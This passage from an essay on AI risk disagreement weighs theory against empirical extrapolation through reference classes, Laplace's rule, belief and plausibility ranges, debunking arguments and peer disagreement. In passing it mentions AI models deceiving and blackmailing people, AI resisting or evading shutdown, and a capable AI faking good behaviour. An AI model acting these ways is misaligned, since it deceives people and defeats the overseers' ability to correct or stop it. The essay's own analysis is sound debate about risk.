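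However, the arguments share some premises. Suppose their first three steps are the same. Those steps are all correct with probability 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so adding more arguments that depend on them cannot raise the probability that at least one argument is sound above 51 per cent. With three arguments, it is about 45 per cent. The claim that future AI will pursue goals consistently is probably a shared step of this kind, so sceptics are right to concentrate on it.

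The writer Jonah Sinick, whom Beckstead quotes, applied similar reasoning to how people explain their opinions. A sensible person who believes something "because of argument Y" may have many weak reasons and have mentioned only one, so refuting Y should change their mind very little. By this reasoning, a sceptic with a vague sense that predictions of doom usually fail and a worried researcher with a dozen inconclusive arguments can both reasonably keep their views after one argument is refuted.

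### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Einstein’s Arrogance*, begins his defence of confidence in untested theory with a possibly apocryphal remark by Albert Einstein. When a journalist asked what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity, Einstein is said to have replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that this reply would not have been as arrogant as it sounds.

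His argument is about how much evidence it takes just to think of the right theory. One bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so picking the correct theory from 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. If Einstein had enough evidence to pick out the equations of general relativity, it would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough. He probably had enough to be very confident before anyone tested the theory by photographing an eclipse.

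Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein could just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that luck can't be the whole explanation, because even if theorists propose ten wrong complex theories for every right one, they succeed far more often than they would by choosing at random from an enormous set of possible theories.

Both points can be correct. If there are ten wrong theories for each right one, a theory has a 1 in 11 chance of being true, compared with 1 in 100 million for a random guess. The theorists must therefore have had about 23 of the 27 bits of evidence needed to identify the true theory. But a reader who knows only that a theorist is confident should still give the theory a 9 per cent chance. To give it a higher probability, the reader needs evidence that distinguishes this theorist from the other ten. Einstein, for example,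 had already been right about special relativity, and general relativity explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. Theories about the goals of superhuman AI have few comparable successes, so Yudkowsky's argument is more a defence of a theorist's own confidence than a reason for anyone else to share it.

The better argument for theory is that an unprecedented event has no close reference class. Before the first atomic explosion, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Experience with earlier bombs was little help, so they did the calculations and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. But nuclear weapons physicists also made theoretical errors. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium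 in the bomb would hardly react.

Reference classes are particularly unhelpful when the event has never occurred in any of them. A standard formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability of an event that has happened in none of n past cases as

1 / (n + 2)

Someone who thinks superhuman AI resembles about 1,000 earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone, gets a 0.1 per cent chance that it will. Someone who thinks only two past events were remotely similar gets 25 per cent. The formula is crude, but both people use base rates and disagree only about which past cases to count.

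### From 0.1 to 25 per cent

Sceptical and worried forecasters began their eight-week debate with median estimates of 0.1 and 25 per cent respectively. A permissivist who accepts that estimates of 50 and 70 per cent can both be rational on the same evidence needn't accept that 0.1 and 25 per cent can. The second pair corresponds to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333, or 5.8 in natural log-odds.

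In the earlier model of trust in theory, the gap between two people's log-odds is the difference in their trust multiplied by the gap between the log-odds that the two methods support. Steinhardt thought it defensible to give current systems twice the weight of thought experiments, or the reverse. If only those two methods count, trust in theory may then range from 1/3 to 2/3. A difference of 1/3 in trust would produce these two estimates only if the methods were 17.4 apart in log-odds. Theory alone would then support a credence of about 99 per cent and extrapolation alone about 0.0003 per cent, and hardly anyone should think extrapolation is that conclusive.

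The gap is easier to excuse if it builds up over six cruxes, as in the earlier model. A person who gives each crux 79 per cent arrives at 25 per cent overall, while one who gives each 32 per cent arrives at 0.1 per cent. If the first person places 2/3 of their trust in one method and the second places 1/3 in it, that method would have to support about 97 per cent on each question and the other method about 5 per cent. That is still a sharp conflict, but people do disagree that sharply about whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

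Both groups of forecasters, however, expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so their disagreement was concentrated on fewer steps. With three steps, one group would have to answer 63 per cent on each and the other 10 per cent, and the methods would have to support about 96 and 0.7 per cent. Permissivism about method can therefore justify much of the gap, but it can justify all of it only if very different weights are reasonable or the methods conflict very sharply. Even if both estimates are rational, one could still be disastrously inaccurate.

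### Separating ignorance from probability

Perhaps neither group should have given a single number. Smith notes that a defender of uniqueness can say that the only rational attitude is often an imprecise credence, which is a range such as 40 to 60 per cent. For AI, the range might run from 0.1 to 25 per cent. This view removes the implausible demand for one exact credence, but philosophers disagree about whether imprecise credences are workable, and many defenders of uniqueness avoid them.

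*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes another alternative. In Lohn's example, we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The two numbers differ because we haven't seen the other three sides. A person asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer conceals how much of the die they haven't seen.

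Lohn suggests dividing an expert's opinion about AI into certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which must add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). The sceptics and the worried forecasters could then have had the same Belief in catastrophe, as in an example Lohn invented.

| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
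|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried forecasters | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example the groups agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics think they have strong evidence against it, while the worried forecasters think they know almost nothing. That could happen if the sceptics counted humanity's long survival as evidence and the others thought it irrelevant to AI. Lohn doesn't believe the example describes the real groups, because the worried forecasters gave positive reasons for their concern, such as the extinction of less intelligent species.

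The method has serious problems of its own. When experts disagree, analysts must choose a rule for combining their opinions, and different rules give different results. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If both are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 per cent. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is about 4 per cent under one common rule and 3 under another. Lohn admits that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability.

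Turning ignorance back into a probability also requires choosing how to divide it between catastrophe and no catastrophe. Lohn's formula divides it in proportion to C and N, so even a tiny amount of evidence can determine the result. Dividing it equally would instead raise the sceptics' probability from 0.1 to 25 per cent and the worried forecasters' from 25 to 50. A government deciding how much to spend on precautions would have to choose between these rules or find another way to act on a range, and it couldn't make that choice from the evidence about AI alone.

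Lohn's more modest practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. A sceptic would then have to say how much humanity's past survival counts against a new kind of danger, and a worried researcher would have to say how much of a 25 per cent estimate comes from evidence and how much from ignorance.

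## Whether the origins of the preference count against it

Permissivism may allow a safety researcher and an engineer to give theory different weights on the same evidence. But suppose each finds out that they would have held the other's view if they had taken the other's first job. Many people would feel less sure of their view after learning this, and some philosophers think they should.

1. People acquire their trust in a method from their training, their colleagues and their temperament.
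2. These influences don't track which method is reliable for predicting advanced AI.
3. Someone who learns this should therefore become less confident in the method they trust.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* illustrates the standard form with an imaginary virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learns that they have caught the virus should abandon the belief, because the virus would make them hold it whether or not it was true. Education is harder to assess, because it changes people's minds partly by giving them reasons.

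### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen used himself as an example in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he could do graduate work at either Harvard or Oxford. One of his teachers in Montreal said that Harvard's W. V. Quine could put Oxford's A. J. Ayer "in his pocket", but Cohen chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. There he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic, meaning true purely because of what its words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), or synthetic, meaning true for some more substantial reason. In his second year he read Quine's argument that there are no analytic truths. He didn't want Quine to be right, so he worked hard to judge the argument fairly, and decided that it failed.

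Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. In some sense, he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

Cohen accepted that he had reasons for his view, but he thought they didn't explain why he differed from his counterparts at Harvard, who had also thought about the question carefully. People brought up to believe that the Earth is round are in a stronger position, because they can justifiably say that their evidence is much better than a flat-earther's. Cohen proposed that you lack good reason to hold a view over a rival one if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of the rival's supporters. He wasn't sure the resulting argument was sound, since it would make a great many ordinary convictions irrational.

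He also rejected a reply that people in the AI debate would naturally give, that most attacks on their own case are superficial. They can say this truthfully because each community knows the most careful version of its own case. Someone at a safety organization will have heard good answers to the usual objections to instrumental convergence, and an engineer will know many elegant ideas that failed in practice. This explains how intelligent people can disagree, but neither has any reason to think the case they would have learned elsewhere is less deep.

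### How far training explains the preference

The evidence that people acquire their trust in theory this way is suggestive at best. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the same fellowship, but there were only about seven of them. Yaden and Anderson found little sign that personality predicts philosophers' opinions, which counts against temperament as an explanation. People could also choose professions that suit the trust they already have, which would make training look more influential than it is. Cohen's story largely avoids this problem because he chose Oxford for the journey, whereas nobody chooses between proving theorems about agents and training language models for a reason like that.

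Some of what people learn at work also bears on whether their preference is correct. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example of an influence that does: he thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. If an engineer distrusts theory because he has watched many theories fail, those failures are evidence for his distrust as well as part of its cause. The debunking argument applies only to the rest of what he picked up, such as admiration for particular colleagues and a habit of not questioning arguments that everyone around him accepts.

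### What learning the cause should change

White doubts that the origin of a belief matters much in itself. According to Vavova, he thinks Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, whatever the cause. Vavova answers that origins can be troubling even when everyone agrees. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out would have a reason to doubt their beliefs. Similarly, if everyone who worked on alignment had learned to think about agents from the same few books, their agreement would not be very reassuring.

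Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks the origins of a preference count against it if they made you break your own standards of reasoning. In one version of his example, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at each are less critical of the local experts' arguments than those standards require. A scholar who learns this should become less confident. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs people's judgement without their noticing, so she should doubt the calculation even if she did it perfectly.

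People on either side of the AI debate could make this kind of mistake. A safety researcher might accept the strict counting argument about AI goals because her colleagues do, although she would reject the same reasoning about whether networks can recognize handwritten digits. An engineer might dismiss a trend in AI abilities, although he would extend a similar trend in computer chip prices. Both would be breaking their own standards, and could find out by trying the same reasoning on another subject.

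In the other version of the example, the two universities teach different standards and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks the scholar may then keep his opinion. One university's standards must be wrong, and the scholar can't independently prove that his own aren't, but nobody can do that for their most basic standards. Elga therefore regards the remaining unease as general scepticism, which the discovery has only brought to mind.

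Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, considers this too lenient. He imagines learning that God gave him his standards. The discovery is reassuring if God chose the correct ones out of benevolence, but disturbing if God chose by tossing coins. Schechter has no independent proof of his standards in either case, but in the first he can explain why they are reliable. He thinks people who lack such an explanation should often become less confident, even if they have followed their standards perfectly.

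Some participants in the AI debate do have explanations. Barak trusts lessons from present models because he expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of them. Yudkowsky trusts arguments about coherent agents because he thinks training that rewards results will remove incoherent behaviour. Each explanation depends on a disputed premise, but Schechter allows explanations that are good only from their holder's point of view. Someone who distrusts theory merely because people in the laboratory talk that way lacks even that kind of explanation.

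Vavova offers a more demanding rule than Elga's. In her example, you read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to bias half the participants towards this conclusion, but won't say which half. You can't use your belief that pet therapy works to argue that you were in the unbiased half. Under Vavova's rule, you have to set aside that belief and the data behind it, and ask how likely you are to be mistaken. If you then have good reason to think you are mistaken, you should adjust your confidence to match. The rule avoids general scepticism because it doesn't require you to prove that you are reliable, which nobody could do for all their beliefs at once.

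By this rule Cohen probably should have worried, since he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well and one of them was producing a mistaken opinion. He could have stopped worrying if he had known, for example, that Quine was a captivating teacher and Ayer a dull one, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt a teacher's views uncritically.

The size of the adjustment depends on how likely it is that training distorted someone's trust in theory, and by how much. In the earlier example about AI resisting shutdown, theory alone supported a credence of 80 per cent and extrapolation alone 10 per cent. A safety researcher whose trust in theory is 0.7 therefore has a credence of 59 per cent. If she decides there is an even chance that her training raised her trust from a more accurate 0.3, she might adopt the average, 0.5, and lower her credence to 45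 per cent. An engineer whose trust in theory is 0.3, and who thinks it equally likely that his training lowered it from a more accurate 0.7, would raise his credence from 31 per cent to 45 per cent. If both sides apply the debunking argument to themselves, their credences move closer together, and neither gains a reason to dismiss the other.

Few people could measure how much their training influenced them. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases," in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He thinks the discovery can still be a reason to investigate the belief further. An engineer in this position might study the strongest theoretical arguments, and a theorist might spend some months working on real models.

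### Training as a source of skill

The main reply to the debunking argument is that good training is supposed to change what people believe. Training lets a radiologist see a tumour in an image that looks like grey fog to untrained people. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate training in psychology and medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in chemistry didn't.

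A particular training may not improve judgement about advanced AI. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of firefighters and other experts, agreed that an expert's intuitions deserve trust only if the expert works in an environment with stable regularities and has learned them through long practice with good feedback. A radiologist can check a diagnosis against later scans and operations. An engineer soon finds out whether a change to a model helped, and a mathematician can find out whether a proof is valid, but neither gets feedback on conclusions about superhuman AI.

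So training probably gives both of them skill at parts of the problem. Thornley drew on training in philosophy to criticize the coherence argument, and Belrose and Pope drew on knowledge of how real networks behave to criticize the counting argument. People with a different education can still check both criticisms. An expert's general feeling that theory is flimsy, or that present systems are irrelevant, is much harder for outsiders to check. It may reflect skill too, but it deserves less weight from anyone who doesn't already share it.

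### Peers and clusters of disagreement

Even if people can defend their training, they still have to decide how far to change their views in response to those who disagree. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. He counts someone as a peer if, before considering the question, you would have expected them to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed.

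In his argument, you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races together. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict every time you disagreed, you could compare verdicts after many races and conclude that you were the better judge. This would be absurd, because nobody has told you which horses won.

Elga thinks people can hold the equal weight view without suspending judgement about nearly every controversial subject, because opponents in such disputes rarely count as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even before considering the arguments about abortion itself, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it, and she needn't give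 Beth's conclusion equal weight.

Applied to AI, this would let a worried researcher discount a sceptic's opinion if she thinks the sceptic is wrong about AI's goals, the speed of change and the difficulty of alignment. The sceptic could discount her opinion for the same reason, so both could follow the equal weight view without changing their positions much.

This defence is weaker if the sceptic's mistakes have a common cause. Suppose the researcher starts out thinking that the sceptic is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets 80 per cent of cruxes right, or a poor one, who gets 40 per cent right. He then gets five cruxes wrong, in her view. A poor judge is three times as likely as a good one to make each mistake (60 per cent against 20). If the mistakes are independent, they multiply the odds that he is a poor judge by 3⁵, or 243, and she can be more than 99 per cent sure that he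 is one. If a single mistake about how far to trust theory produced all five, it multiplies the odds only by 3, and the probability that he is a poor judge is 75 per cent.

She may still expect him to be wrong about a sixth crux, because the same mistake would affect that answer too. But her low opinion of him is now based on one judgement about method, which is what they disagree about.

Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat the whole cluster as one large issue and ask whether Beth is a peer about that. He replies that once Ann has set aside so much of her moral and political outlook, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. It makes sense to ask what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not if you ignored the fact that people have bodies. He adds that people who disagree less deeply and share much of their outlook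 may well have to count each other as peers and move their views a good deal closer together.

The disagreement about AI may be of this shallower kind. The worried and sceptical forecasters had similar expectations of AI's abilities by 2100 and understood each other's arguments fairly well. If they differ mainly in how they weigh theoretical argument against empirical extrapolation, they can set that difference aside and still know a lot about each other's competence. However, they also disagree about what competence is, since each group would learn most from its own kind of expert. Elga notes a similar problem for Ann, whose views about which abilities make someone good at ethics are part of her ethical outlook. The better a difference in trust explains the clusters, the easier it is to isolate, and the weaker the number of disagreements becomes as a reason to ignore the other side.

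The same reasoning limits how much reassurance people can take from others who share their view. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers should outweigh your own if they assessed the question independently, but colleagues who learned how to weigh theory from the same few teachers haven't done that.

### Four checks

The origin of a preference therefore doesn't settle whether it is reasonable. Four checks can help show whether someone has examined it.

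1. It applies equally to unwelcome conclusions. A person who trusts theory only when they like the result is following the result.
2. It varies with the subject. Methods succeed in some fields and fail in others, so someone who gives theory the same weight everywhere probably hasn't looked at where it works.
3. Its holder names in advance what would reduce it. Otherwise almost any outcome can seem compatible with the preferred method.
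4. It survives learning where it came from. Its holder can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the disputed conclusions about AI.

Passing all four does not guarantee that someone is right about AI, and a person who fails them all could still be right by luck. Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what people have thought about privately.

**Unwelcome conclusions.** In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the institute now called MIRI, originally to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, which he expected to be good by default. He says theoretical reasoning about goals later convinced him that this was a terrible mistake. He deserves credit for accepting a conclusion he disliked, but after two decades of warnings he has a stake in it. A better test now is how people who rely on theory treat results that weaken the case for alarm. Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's criticism,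 and Grace wrote a long list of objections to a case she had partly defended.

Amodei, who distrusts theory, extends the trend in AI abilities to a conclusion that alarms him. But his company benefits when people expect AI to become very capable, so the conclusion is only partly bad news for him. He more clearly accepts bad news when he cites deception and blackmail by AI models as evidence of real danger, since a developer would have reason to explain that behavior away.

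LeCun and Kokotajlo each use different methods for different questions. LeCun uses mathematics to argue that language models are a dead end, and the history of jet engines to argue that engineers can make AI safe. He sets aside the strong trend in models' ability in the first case and distrusts speculation about the future in the second, but both arguments are reassuring. Kokotajlo extrapolates the trend in ability but apparently not the good behaviour of present models, and both choices make him more worried. Each man might be adapting his method to the subject or choosing whichever method suits his conclusion.

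To tell these apart, we need a reason for the switch that doesn't rely on the conclusion. Kokotajlo could say that a capable AI might fake good behaviour but can hardly fake the ability to finish a difficult task. LeCun could say that the reliability of a long answer is a mathematical question, whereas engineers have always learned about safety by building things. Both reasons are respectable, but they would be more convincing if each man also accepted them where they hurt his case.

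Other people more clearly vary their trust from theory to theory. Yudkowsky claimed much less confidence in expected utility than in thermodynamics. Blake, the sceptical forecaster who thought reality usually overwhelms theory, made an exception for theories with a good mathematical basis.

Both sides do worst at naming what would reduce their trust in the kind of reasoning they prefer. Yudkowsky had little to offer when Ngo asked for advance predictions, though Wentworth did better with his testable claim about bacteria. Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for telling an unfalsifiable story, but the same standard applies to them. If they would never trust an argument about superhuman AI until someone had built such a system, their distrust of theory is equally unfalsifiable.

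The forecasters in the eight-week debate said what would change their estimates of the risk, which is different from saying what would change their trust in a method. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group, but it would do so because they trust theory, and it wouldn't reduce that trust. Similarly, a sceptic who becomes alarmed after seeing an AI evade shutdown is still relying on observation. A harder question for the concerned group is how many failed predictions about the goals of AI systems would make them trust theory less. Sceptics could be asked how many successful predictions would make them trust it more.

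Christiano came closest to answering such a question when he said beforehand what an AI gold medal at the olympiad would imply about his own estimates.

Amodei traces his distrust of theory to his years of work with real AI systems, and Yudkowsky thinks his opponents lack experience with deep generalizations. Each man implies that his experience taught him something the other side missed, much as Cohen thought himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. They might be right, but to satisfy Vavova they would need evidence, independent of their own conclusions about AI, that people with their experience judge questions like this one better. Amodei's experience is with systems weaker than the ones in dispute, and Yudkowsky's examples come from other subjects.

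Steinhardt is more open about where his weighting comes from. He argues only for the limits of the reasonable range and treats his own place within it as a matter of taste. Because he claims so little for his preference, the debunking argument does little to undermine it. But the preference also gives him no grounds for reporting one precise number. If trust in theory may reasonably lie anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and the two methods support credences of 80 and 10 per cent that AI will resist shutdown, the weighted average could be anything from 33 to 57 per cent.
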